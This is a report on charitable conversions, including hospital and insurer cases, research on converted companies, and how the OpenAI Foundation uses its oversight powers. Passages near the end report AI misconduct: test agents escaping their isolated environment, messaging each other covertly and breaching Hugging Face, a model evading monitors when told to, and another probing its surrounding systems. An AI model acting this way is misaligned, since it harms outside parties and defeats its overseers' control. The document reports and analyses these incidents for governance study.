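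On 27 July 2026 Judge Julianna Earp partly decided the case. She ruled that HCA must actually provide the services, rejecting its argument that it need only supply rooms, equipment and staff for any doctors who chose to use them. She dismissed a claim about ear, nose and throat surgery because the state had offered no evidence of a lapse in 2023. She could not determine whether "shall not discontinue" requires HCA to keep services at their 2019 level or only forbids it to abolish them, because the emails supported both readings.

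The promise about emergency care was slightly more exact, since it required care to stay "generally consistent" with the hospital's trauma program. National standards for such programs allow at most two intensive care patients per nurse. HCA's chief nurse said the hospital exceeded that ratio fewer than four times a month. Earp thought a court could still find this too often. Because of the word "generally", even a promise tied to a published number may need a trial.

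The case had no trial date when Earp ruled. In October HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the agreement (North Carolina Health News, *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority*, 2026). The lawsuit has already taken up three of the ten years, which end in early 2029. After that, HCA can drop a service if it lacks the doctors or clinical staff to provide it.

### Who can enforce a condition

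Regulators who license the company can enforce conditions most quickly. Blue Cross of California accepted that if it broke an undertaking, Ehnes's department could fine it, order it to stop a practice or freeze its enrollment. A freeze gives an insurer a strong reason to settle because it cannot take new customers.

Attorneys general usually have to sue, but they can do so long after a deal. Kentucky's insurance department let Anthem absorb the state's Blue Cross plan in 1993 without considering what the plan owed to charity. The attorney general sued in 1997, and two years later Anthem agreed to put $45 million into a new foundation. Ohio's attorney general obtained $28 million from Anthem in a similar settlement. A late lawsuit can still recover money, but it can't undo the release of a dangerous AI model.

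The Mission case exposed a further risk for attorneys general. HCA argued that the state could not claim the agreement protected service levels, because the state's own lawyers had believed otherwise in 2019. This defense is called estoppel, and courts seldom allow it against a government that is using its public powers. Earp held that the attorney general's right to enforce the purchase agreement is different because it comes from a contract, but she left the trial to decide whether the defense succeeds. California's memorandum with OpenAI is also a contract. If California's courts took the same view, OpenAI might be able to defend itself with what state officials wrote or said during the 2025 review.

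A foundation can enforce the promises only if the contract gives it the right, as Dogwood's did, and members of the public can almost never enforce them. Consumer groups won a settlement for charity in Georgia, but private plaintiffs who sued HCA over Mission relied on antitrust law instead of the purchase agreement. In 2026 a judge refused to let them proceed as a class, according to North Carolina Health News' *Antitrust lawsuit against Mission, HCA hits roadblock* (2026).

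### Why foundations hesitate to sue

Dogwood had the right to sue first, and the attorney general could act only if Dogwood failed to take appropriate steps within 40 days of his notice. Earp did not explain in the order why Dogwood left the case to the state, but a foundation in its position has several reasons to stay out of court.

One reason for Dogwood not to sue HCA was money. A lawsuit would mean years of legal bills, and a win would improve care at the hospital without necessarily bringing the foundation anything. It could spend the same money on clinics with much more certain results. Dogwood also knew that the attorney general could sue if it did not. This backstop protects patients when a foundation is passive, but it also gives the foundation less reason to act.

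A regional health foundation may also need the hospital's cooperation. Many of the clinics and charities it supports send patients there, and its directors may know the hospital's managers personally.

Foundations that hold stock have a stronger reason not to sue, since a successful lawsuit could reduce the value of their own shares. The OpenAI Foundation is in this position, and most of its directors also help run the company they would be suing. The Foundation can replace the company's board or halt a release without going to court, while Dogwood could do neither at Mission. But if the company withheld the staff or test results it owes the Foundation under their contracts, the Foundation might have to sue or do without them.

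### The health conditions beside the 2025 agreements

The 2025 agreements avoid the mistake that hurt Massachusetts most, which was setting an end date. OpenAI cannot wait for its promises to expire, but the Foundation could still give up the Class N shares that many of those promises depend on.

The OpenAI conditions are weaker on measurement. It is easy to tell whether the Foundation gave California 21 days' notice or appointed a second director of its own. But the committee's powers and the mission-only clause both depend on the term "safety and security", which is about as open to argument as "shall not discontinue" was in the Mission sale. The state's lawyers noticed that ambiguity before they approved the sale, and their successors are still litigating over it. OpenAI and the states could agree on a definition of "safety and security" now, before a dispute arises.

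Monitoring is also limited. California officials meet OpenAI's managers every quarter, but no independent monitor reports to the state. The best evidence against HCA came from doctors, nurses and federal inspectors, who could walk through the emergency department. No agency routinely inspects AI laboratories this way, so California depends heavily on what OpenAI's managers and employees tell it.

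The penalty is an ordinary lawsuit. A clause like Steward's would be easy to write. For example, it could require the company to pay a fixed sum to an independent safety charity each time it released a major model without giving the committee the test results. The sum would have to be very large to matter to a company worth over a trillion dollars.

| | Anthem and WellPoint, 2004 | Caritas and Steward, 2010 | Mission and HCA, 2019 | OpenAI, 2025 |
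|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurability | High for dividends, low for premiums | High for spending and closures | Low, since no service levels are set | High for notices and appointments, low for safety |
| Monitoring | Annual company reports, plus state audits at the company's expense | Five years of state monitoring, with $1.5 million from Steward | Independent monitor and yearly forms signed by the hospital | Annual company report and regular meetings with California |
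| Duration | Dividend cap through 2006, premium promise for at least three years | Three years, partly extended to five | Ten years, with a weaker duty afterward | No end date |
| Penalty | Fines, enrollment freeze or lawsuit | Spending shortfall paid to charity, otherwise a lawsuit | Lawsuit | Lawsuit |

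## What studies found about converted companies and conversion foundations

Conversions that end in a lawsuit or a bankruptcy get the most attention, and they are probably worse than average. Economists and doctors have also studied large numbers of conversions, tracking prices, patients and profits for years afterward. In most of those cases the charity took the proceeds and gave up ownership, so the studies give some idea of how a company behaves when no owner with a mission is trying to steer it.

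### Comparing companies that converted with those that did not

A 2014 study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with similar hospitals that stayed nonprofit. The comparison helps separate the effect of converting from changes that could raise profit margins at every hospital, such as a better economy or higher payments from insurers. Margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others, according to *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist. The estimated effect of converting is the difference, 1.8 points.

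This method removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, but it leaves other explanations open. Nonprofit hospitals usually convert after years of losses, and a hospital at its lowest point may recover without converting. A conversion also tends to bring new managers, money for repairs and membership in a chain at about the same time, so researchers cannot easily tell which of these changed the hospital. Conversion may also change the comparison group. If a converted hospital discourages patients who cannot pay, some will go to the nonprofit hospital nearby, which may be in that group.

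### Blue Cross premiums

Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, addressed the problem of neighbors by comparing whole local markets, including rival insurers. She studied Blue Cross plans that became for-profit in 28 markets across 11 states, using data on employers' health insurance from 1997 to 2009. An earlier version, written with Subramaniam Ramanarayanan and excerpted in The Incidental Economist's *for vs not for profit insurers*, also examined markets where a plan had tried to convert and failed. Prices in the two sets of markets had moved similarly beforehand, which makes it less likely that plans converted because they expected prices to rise.

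After conversion, premiums did not change reliably on average across all markets. But they rose by about 13 percent in markets where the Blue Cross plan had held more than a fifth of the business, and rivals there raised their prices by similar amounts. In the other markets, the change was roughly zero. An insurer with 5 percent of a market loses customers if it raises prices alone, but one with 40 percent can expect rivals to follow. The large nonprofit plans already had this power before converting and apparently had not fully used it.

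The price increase was gradual. In the markets where Blue Cross was large, it was about 2 percent in the year of conversion, 6 percent a year later, 8 percent after two years and 12.5 percent from the third year on, according to estimates in Dafny's online appendix. Regulators' conditions often lasted only three years, so some would have expired as the increase reached its peak.

Better insurance could have justified higher prices. Dafny tested this by estimating how attractive employees found each plan, apart from its price and other measured features. She found no sign that the converted plans had become more attractive. For better insurance to explain the higher prices, rivals would also have had to improve by about the same amount at the same time, which is hard to believe.

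The 11 states had fewer than 11 separate conversions because the plans in eight of them belonged to one company, Anthem. Anthem was a mutual company, meaning that its policyholders owned it, until it listed its stock in 2001. In the other three states, Missouri, New York and Wisconsin, a foundation or a public fund received most of the stock. Dafny found that premiums rose by about 6 percent on average after mutual companies became for-profit and fell by about 8 percent after nonprofits did so directly, though so few nonprofits converted that the fall could easily be chance.

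The charities that held the stock probably don't explain the fall in premiums, because the voting trusts left them almost no way to influence them. New York seems to account for much of the fall. When Dafny leaves that state out, the estimate for markets where Blue Cross was small turns from negative to positive. Her study is therefore good evidence of what happens when a dominant insurer gains shareholders, and weaker evidence about nonprofits in particular.

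### Who got insurance

Lieber (2017), in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*, found that coverage rose after Blue Cross plans converted, contrary to opponents' fear that for-profit plans would insure fewer people. He used census survey answers that people aged 22 to 64 gave from 1987 to 2008 to compare 16 states where a plan converted with the rest. Five years after a conversion, the share of people with insurance was 1.4 percentage points higher than he would otherwise have expected, and the number of uninsured was 9 percent lower. Coverage did not rise in the same way in states where a plan had tried to convert and failed.

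All of the gain went to people in good health and without disabilities. It also appeared only in states without community rating, a rule that limits how much more insurers can charge sick people than healthy ones. Lieber concluded that the plans had probably insured more high-risk people as nonprofits than they did after converting. In Dafny's figures, rival insurers spent a larger share of their premiums on medical care after a conversion, which is consistent with sicker customers having moved to them.

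The two economists' results can both be true. Dafny studied employers' plans, where a dominant insurer could charge more, while Lieber counted everyone with private insurance, including people who bought their own. An insurer that avoids sick customers can offer healthy ones a good price. That would increase the number of insured people, even though the people states had originally wanted Blue Cross to protect may have been worse off.

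### Hospitals, poor patients and deaths

Joynt and her colleagues found that hospitals could convert and become more profitable without treating patients worse. Jha told the Harvard Gazette (*Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014) that in trying to improve care, "focusing on things like for-profit or nonprofit status is a distraction".

A later and larger study by Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2023), reached a much less favorable conclusion.

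| | Joynt and colleagues | Herpfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that converted | 237 | 509, out of 5,064 |
| Comparison | Similar hospitals in the same region | Hospitals whose states made conversion easier or harder |
| Finances | Margins up 1.8 points more than at the others | Higher charges for drugs and supplies, and more profitable surgery |
| Quality | No meaningful change in deaths or standard of care | Lower patient satisfaction, and worse health locally |
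| Poor patients | Same share of poor patients among those on Medicare | Fewer Medicaid patients and emergency visits, and less social work |

The studies covered different patients. Joynt and her colleagues used records from Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people over 65. Medicare pays the hospital whether the patient is rich or poor, so a for-profit hospital has little reason to turn away poorer Medicare patients. The researchers had no reliable measure of charity care and could not rule out that it had fallen. Herpfer and colleagues studied emergency rooms and Medicaid, the government program for the poor, both of which often lose money for a hospital.

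They also tried to account for the fact that failing hospitals are the ones that convert. They scored each state from 0 to 3, with one point each for requiring the attorney general's approval of a conversion, another agency's approval, and a "certificate of need" for major changes of ownership and investment. Hospitals in states with high scores were much less likely to convert. If a state's score is unrelated to how well a hospital was doing, differences between hospitals in strict and lenient states show the effect of conversion itself.

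That assumption may not hold, because the laws could affect care directly. A certificate-of-need law can stop a hospital from adding beds even if it never converts, and an attorney general who has to approve a sale may attach conditions that protect emergency rooms. Herpfer and colleagues showed that the laws did not affect unrelated mergers or conversions from for-profit to nonprofit, which only partly addresses this concern.

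Earlier research was mixed. *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, a review with its own analysis of discharge records, found that after hospitals converted, deaths in the hospital did not change but pneumonia complications became more common. It also cited other research finding that more patients died after going home. It found no effect on how readily hospitals admitted Medicaid or uninsured patients, which conflicts with what Herpfer and colleagues found about Medicaid.

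### Conduct without an owner that has a mission

Conversion seems to have changed conduct most where a company could earn more from customers who could not easily leave, or spend less on people who brought in little revenue, and least where an outsider paid for the service and published the results. Safety work at an AI company is more like emergency care than surgery paid for by Medicare, because it costs the company money, much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers, and outsiders cannot easily see when the company does less of it.

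Herpfer and colleagues also explain why the nonprofit hospitals had behaved better. Converted hospitals, which no longer had a tax exemption to lose, cut the services that the IRS had required for it, so much of their earlier conduct may have come from tax law rather than charitable directors. OpenAI's case differs because its business already had investors before the recapitalization, and the 2025 agreements replaced some old obligations with new ones. Still, the finding is a reason to care more about who enforces a mission than about how sincerely directors hold it.

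None of these studies compares conversions in which a charity kept control with those in which it left. The nearest evidence is about hospitals bought by owners with a mission. *Mission vs. Margin* found that when Catholic health systems bought hospitals, the share offering chaplaincy rose by about 10 percentage points relative to hospitals that weren't bought, with a plausible range of 1 to 19. So an owner can change what a hospital does, but these owners controlled the whole hospital, and chaplains cost little compared with an emergency room.

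### How many conversion foundations there are

Counts of conversion foundations vary with the definition. In *Health legacy foundations* (2014), Niggel and Brandon found 306, with a combined $26.2 billion in 2010. Inside Philanthropy's *These Health Foundations Are Everywhere. And They're Stepping Up Their Game* cited the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit consultancy, which counted 228 and put their grants at over $1.3 billion a year. In *Update from the Field* (2021), Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, listed 303, with a combined total of almost $40 billion in 2018. The OpenAI Foundation's stock was worth more than three times that 2018 total at the end of 2025.

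Most conversion foundations are small. In 2018 their average assets were $142 million, but the median was $54 million, and only nine held more than $1 billion. About two-thirds came from single hospitals and 14 percent from health plans. Niggel and Brandon found that foundations from health plans had, on average, more than three times the assets of the others, usually served a larger area, and were more likely to take part in advocacy.

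About half of conversion foundations are public charities, like the OpenAI Foundation, and 46 percent are private foundations. The other 3 percent are social welfare organizations, which can lobby freely. In Treanor and Dann's survey in *Update from the Field* (2017), all of these had come from health plans. They are exempt from the tax limit on how much of a company a private foundation may own, which would have been useful to a charity paid in stock.

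Treanor and Dann received answers from 104 foundations. Their boards averaged 14 directors, and 80 percent of the foundations used a board committee to find new directors. At 11 percent, public officials such as governors or attorneys general nominated or chose some directors. Many foundations required directors to live in the area or to know about health care.

Eighty-seven percent of the foundations had no continuing financial relationship with the organization that converted. A few of the others owned part of it or held stock in its buyer. *The Role of Healthcare Conversion Foundations in Investing in Population Health* (Balio, Galler and Meit, 2024) cites an estimate that about a third are still engaged with the organization they came from, but that presumably includes ties without ownership, such as joint projects. A conversion foundation that appoints its old company's directors is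 therefore very unusual.

### Four foundations after the money arrived

The California Endowment, which received most of the WellPoint money, had $3.5 billion in 1999, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Health-Conversion Funds Hold $16-Billion in Assets*. By 2018 it had $3.8 billion, about a quarter less after inflation. Balio and colleagues report that it has given away nearly as much since its founding as the $3 billion or more it still holds.

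The California Endowment at first mostly paid for services, then moved toward advocacy and policy change. In 2010 it started a ten-year, $1 billion program in 14 poor communities that worked on school discipline and neighborhood safety as well as health care. It also campaigned for public health insurance for immigrants without legal status. California opened Medi-Cal to children in this group in 2016 and to adults of all ages by 2024, but stopped enrolling new adults from the group in January 2026 to save money.

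The California HealthCare Foundation, its smaller sister, has put much of its effort into providing information. It has paid for health journalism, and it publishes figures on the state's insurers, including their market shares and how much of their premiums they spend on care. Those insurers include Anthem Blue Cross, the successor to the insurer that endowed the foundation.

The Missouri Foundation for Health had $1.1 billion in 2018. It has spent heavily on reducing smoking, and in 2013 it started the Cover Missouri campaign to sign people up for insurance under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform. It hoped to bring the uninsured rate below 5 percent in five years, but the rate stayed well above that. The campaign also sent customers to insurers that sold policies under the act, including Anthem, which by then owned the old Missouri Blue Cross plan. The foundation did not have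 to steer the company because its goal happened to match the company's interest.

The New York Health Foundation started much smaller because the state had taken 95 percent of the proceeds from Empire's conversion. It opened in 2006, and one of its first large efforts was a $35 million campaign against diabetes. Since then it has worked on primary care, healthy food and veterans' health, and on helping patients see prices and their own medical records.

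None of the four foundations is known for a campaign against its former company. The closest example is the California Endowment's grants to Health Access, a coalition of consumer groups that pressed for state review of premiums after Anthem announced increases of up to 39 percent in 2010. California passed a law that year requiring insurers to file and justify increases in advance, though regulators cannot reject them. Anthem's conduct had caused a public outcry, so the law might have passed without the Endowment's money. But the law covered every insurer, which the Endowment could not have achieved as a WellPoint shareholder.

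### The charge of drift

A conversion foundation's money is supposed to serve the original nonprofit's purpose, but Treanor and Dann report that over the previous decade foundations had expanded their grants to include housing, transportation, education and economic development. A critic could fairly question whether spending on school discipline serves the original purpose of a nonprofit health insurer.

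Lieber's findings strengthen this criticism. States gave Blue Cross plans tax advantages so that they would insure people whom other insurers refused, and those people may have lost the most from the conversions. A grant for a park does little for someone with heart disease who can no longer buy a policy. On this view, a foundation should first have looked for the people the converted plan had dropped.

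Foundations answer that income, housing and schooling affect health at least as much as medical care does, and that a grant maker cannot replace an insurer. A foundation with $50 million a year could pay the full costs of only a few thousand seriously ill people, while changing the law can reach many more. The Affordable Care Act later barred insurers from charging sick people more, which Lieber thinks largely solved the problem that conversions may have worsened. The Endowment's neighborhood work and its campaigns for public insurance were both classed as policy change, but the campaigns were closer to Blue Cross's original purpose.

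### Whether to sell the stock or hold it

The California Endowment's record is a good argument for selling shares in the converted company. Its grants and remaining assets total about $6 billion, none of which now depends on how one insurer does. A foundation with diversified investments can also fund critics of its old company without lowering the value of its own portfolio.

Holding shares can earn more than selling them, as it did when WellChoice's share price rose. But such gains depend on luck, and most charities cannot take the risk of relying on them. They also don't affect whether the owner can influence the company.

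A better reason to hold the stock is that a company's conduct can matter far more than the foundation's grants. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer collects $5 billion a year in a market it dominates, and that after conversion it raises premiums by the 13 percent in Dafny's earlier estimate. Its customers would pay an extra $650 million a year. A foundation with $1 billion that spends 5 percent a year would give away $50 million. If holding the stock let the foundation prevent even a tenth of the increase, it would save people $65 million a year, more than all its grants. But the foundation would have to be willing to do so even though higher premiums would raise the value of its shares.

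This argument fails for the insurers' foundations because their stock gave them no say over premiums. It is much stronger for the OpenAI Foundation, whose control over releases could prevent harm that no grant could repair. But the Foundation would keep that control even if it sold all its ordinary stock. If it had sold the whole stake at the $180 billion value reported in early 2026 and spent 5 percent a year, it would have given away $9 billion annually, about seven times what Bridgespan's 228 foundations gave together. It would not have to spend that much, because the 5 percent annual minimum applies only to private foundations and the Foundation is a public charity.

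The Foundation will find it harder to sell its shares once OpenAI goes public. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and its safety committee may know that a major release is in trouble before investors do. US law forbids trading on important nonpublic information. The Foundation would probably have to schedule its sales in advance and keep to that schedule whatever its committee later learned, or else sell only when it had no such information.

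## How the OpenAI Foundation has used its powers so far

Other charities' experience can only suggest what the OpenAI Foundation might do. The Foundation also has its own record, which begins two years before the recapitalization, when it was still called OpenAI, Inc.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair, and Brockman resigned from the company that day. The directors had the legal right to do this because the nonprofit controlled the operating business outright. The business's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision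 minutes before the public did.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and some considered suing the directors. The crisis also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. Late on Tuesday the board agreed that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

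No legal document gave the employees or Microsoft a say in who ran OpenAI. But the company consisted mainly of people who knew how to build the models, and they could resign. Microsoft supplied the computers and held a license to much of the technology, so it could have hired them and continued the work. The nonprofit would then have had complete legal control of a company with few engineers.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. That argument is strongest if a collapse would have stopped the work. But Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, so the work would probably have moved to an owner with no charitable mission, which gave the board a mission-based reason to back down. Nobody knows how many employees would have left, since signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. In 2024, Toner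 and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors, wrote that a company's self-governance could not reliably withstand profit incentives.

Delaying a model should provoke less resistance than dismissing a popular chief executive. Few employees would resign because a product came out a month late, and a competitor could gain little by hiring those who did. But OpenAI's reported valuation is more than 14 times what it was in November 2023, so its employees have far more to lose. A long delay just before a stock listing could bring back the pressure from employees seen in 2023.

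### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the nonprofit has changed a safety decision came out of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) listed breach of charitable trust among at least 21 claims. The trial began in federal court in Oakland on 27 April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust. But several of the Foundation's directors testified under oath at the trial.

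Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified on 12 May that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, its requests for information or data before its final review had also caused delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, adds that Kolter reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

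If the managers would otherwise have released those models sooner, the committee steered the company at least twice. The informal inquiries may have mattered more. Managers who lost a week because the committee wanted more data will probably prepare the data in advance next time, and outsiders would never hear of a disagreement.

The testimony leaves the size of this influence unclear, because the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee took its present form in September 2024, with Kolter as chair, so either delay may have come before the recapitalization. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee's authority, or because the delays were too short to be worth contesting. Waiting a few days for a test result costs the company very little, but a three-month delay while a competitor released a similar model could cost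 billions. There is no public evidence that the committee has ever asked for a delay like that.

Kolter was also testifying in a case where OpenAI benefited from showing that the nonprofit's control was real. But he was under oath, and he described his power cautiously, with the words "sort of formally."

### The slower release of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its most capable model, because it thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August. It also reports that the company delayed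 parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

The committee has the power to require steps like these, but nothing public shows that it did. *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, describe the delays and safeguards as the company's own work and do not mention the committee. Kolter's reference to a "final review" implies that the committee looks at major models before release, so it presumably approved this one, though whether it asked for changes is unknown.

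Management also had its own reasons to slow down. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company a few weeks earlier, and a second incident would have badly damaged a company preparing to go public. So while the delay is good evidence that OpenAI can slow down, it is weak evidence that the Foundation made it do so.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI rated Astra Critical before updating its Preparedness Framework. The framework lists no safeguards for a Critical model because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. The company promised an update on 18 August. The group concludes that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards. OpenAI says the safeguards it built "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for a release under the framework.

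The release also involved the kind of choice the mission-only clause exists for. OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and when researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But it seemed better behaved. In a test that simulated a hacking evaluation without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

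A careful director could conclude from these results that the release served the mission, or that it should wait for better monitoring. The clause requires the company's directors to decide without considering the sales lost by waiting, and the committee could have delayed the release. The public doesn't know how any of them weighed the question, or whether management presented it to them that way.

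### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models. About 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) escaped their isolated test environment and found a way to communicate with one another. About 700 of them then spent roughly two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached internal credentials, private code and five customer datasets. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

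Not For Private Gain has put together a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

- On 12 May the agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal system. An OpenAI team noticed this that month but did not understand its significance.
- On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
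- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had not known that its own models were responsible.
- On 21 July OpenAI announced that they were.

OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring tools, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee did before 16 July. If managers told the committee about the crashed server, it could have asked for a pause before 7 July, though it is unclear whether its approval right covers internal tests. If they did not, Kolter's right to the same information as the company's directors was of little use, because the directors probably did not know either.

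It is fairer to judge the committee on whether it asked, at any time since 2024, which safeguards ran during the most dangerous evaluations than on whether its part-time directors noticed a threat that OpenAI's own engineers had misunderstood. The committee's authority covers the company's safety processes for developing models, and the monitoring gap was a process failure that this question could have exposed. The committee may have asked and received a wrong answer, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows this.

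Not For Private Gain infers from this that the committee may not be exercising the independent oversight that the 2025 agreements intended. The *OpenAI Report Card* also points to staffing decisions, reporting that OpenAI dissolved four safety-focused teams over about two years, the last of them the Preparedness team, just before the breach. It is unclear whether OpenAI treated this as a safety decision for the committee.

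OpenAI responded by pausing training, publishing a technical report and cooperating with an independent investigation. It has said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, and that the committee would oversee its inquiry into the incident. That oversight is appropriate, but the committee would be examining events in which its own performance is at issue. OpenAI can also fairly point out that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, but those cases began with a vendor's mistake in setting up the test and did not involve hundreds of agents working together.

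### Paul Christiano and the other directors

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI announced the breach. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The Foundation said he had been "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

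Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced models. In that job he will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government will have less of his expertise now that he is on the committee.

The appointment also met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card* says it looked more like public relations than planning. It may have been both, but OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone much less likely to object. In September 2024 OpenAI named Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman to the committee. If those members have not changed, Christiano is the fifth, and he and Kolter are the only members who do not help direct the company. They would need one more vote to win a contested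 decision.

The other nine Foundation directors all sit on the company's board, and several have further ties to its business (six, by Not For Private Gain's count). The *OpenAI Report Card* gives figures for some of their stakes.

| Director | Outside role | Tie to OpenAI's business |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investor in many companies | Stakes of over $2 billion in about nine companies that have dealt with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy |
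| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's Poe service is a major customer, and D'Angelo owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Head of Nubank | Customer |
| Robin Vince | Head of BNY | Customer |

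Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 agreements. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all hold stock in Cerebras. According to the news site ArcaMax, the coalition Eyes on OpenAI called the deal "evidence of self-dealing" in a letter to California's attorney general. The coalition argued that the deal should have triggered OpenAI's disclosure policy and the state's procedure for approving contracts in which a charity's directors have a financial interest. That procedure may not apply if the contract was with the company and not the charity. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings.

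None of these ties proves that a director has put money ahead of safety. A shareholder in one of OpenAI's suppliers gains when OpenAI trains larger models and attracts more users, and so has a financial reason to favor speed. A customer's interest is more mixed. Vince runs one of the world's largest custodian banks, which has as much to lose from AI systems that can break into computers as it has to gain from using AI. Altman is the only director who also works for the company, so on a narrow reading of the 2025 agreements, most of the board is independent.

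### Grants and oversight staff

The Foundation has been much more open about its charitable work. At the recapitalization it pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience" (helping society cope with the risks of AI), but set no date for spending the money. It gave away $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, spending the full pledge would take 25 years. The rate can rise, and a sudden 24-fold increase is already hard for a new organization to manage well.

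Not For Private Gain calls this slow for a charity with almost $200 billion in stock. The group also notes that Altman expects OpenAI to have what he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, the next year or two matter far more than the 2040s.

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, leads the AI resilience program, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of medical research, leads the work on diseases. By September the Foundation still had no chief executive, and no one on its staff was publicly known to have the job of overseeing the company.

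Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave OpenAI's explanation at the Musk trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff who worked on AI safety research, he said that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is partly right, since the company has the models, computers and researchers, and a second laboratory inside the charity would waste money. But even if the charity does no research, a committee that reviews the company's safety work needs people to read the test results, ask for missing ones and notice when a safeguard was not running.

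Cost could not have stopped the Foundation from getting specialists. Twenty of them at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 2 percent of the $1 billion it plans to give away. It would not have to pay them itself, because the company must supply the staff the Foundation reasonably needs. It may already be borrowing the company's engineers. If so, the public record understates its capacity, and OpenAI could answer its critics by publishing how many engineers the Foundation borrows.

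The critics also worry that the Foundation is paying for things that benefit the company. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. OpenAI has also reportedly proposed that AI companies give the federal government 5 percent of their stock. OpenAI's share would be worth $62.5 billion at its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. The company has not said whether that stock would be newly issued or come from an existing holder such as the Foundation, so this is only a concern for now. Taking it from the Foundation would clearly test whether the Foundation's board defends the charity's property against the company.

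### What outsiders can verify

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the commitments in the 2025 agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, including its duties to keep its headquarters in California and publish its Charter. It only presumed compliance on eight others, because nothing public suggested a breach. It marked three as potentially breached: the mission-only clause, the supply of staff to the Foundation, and the independence of most of the company's directors. It rated the commitment on protecting teenagers as partly met and could not yet judge the remaining three. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of those three.

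These are critics' judgments, and the potential breaches are inferences. For example, the group questions whether OpenAI complies with the mission-only clause because the Hugging Face breach and other incidents make it doubt that the company gives safety enough priority in practice. But directors can follow the clause and still make a mistake, and a security failure doesn't show what they considered.

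The company's annual report on its mission could settle some of this. The first was due about the end of October 2026, and as of September the company had not published it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in the report when the committee had used its powers, what it knew before the breach, how much staff support it had, and how it understood "safety and security". The company could meet its reporting duty without answering any of these questions.

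### California's lawsuit

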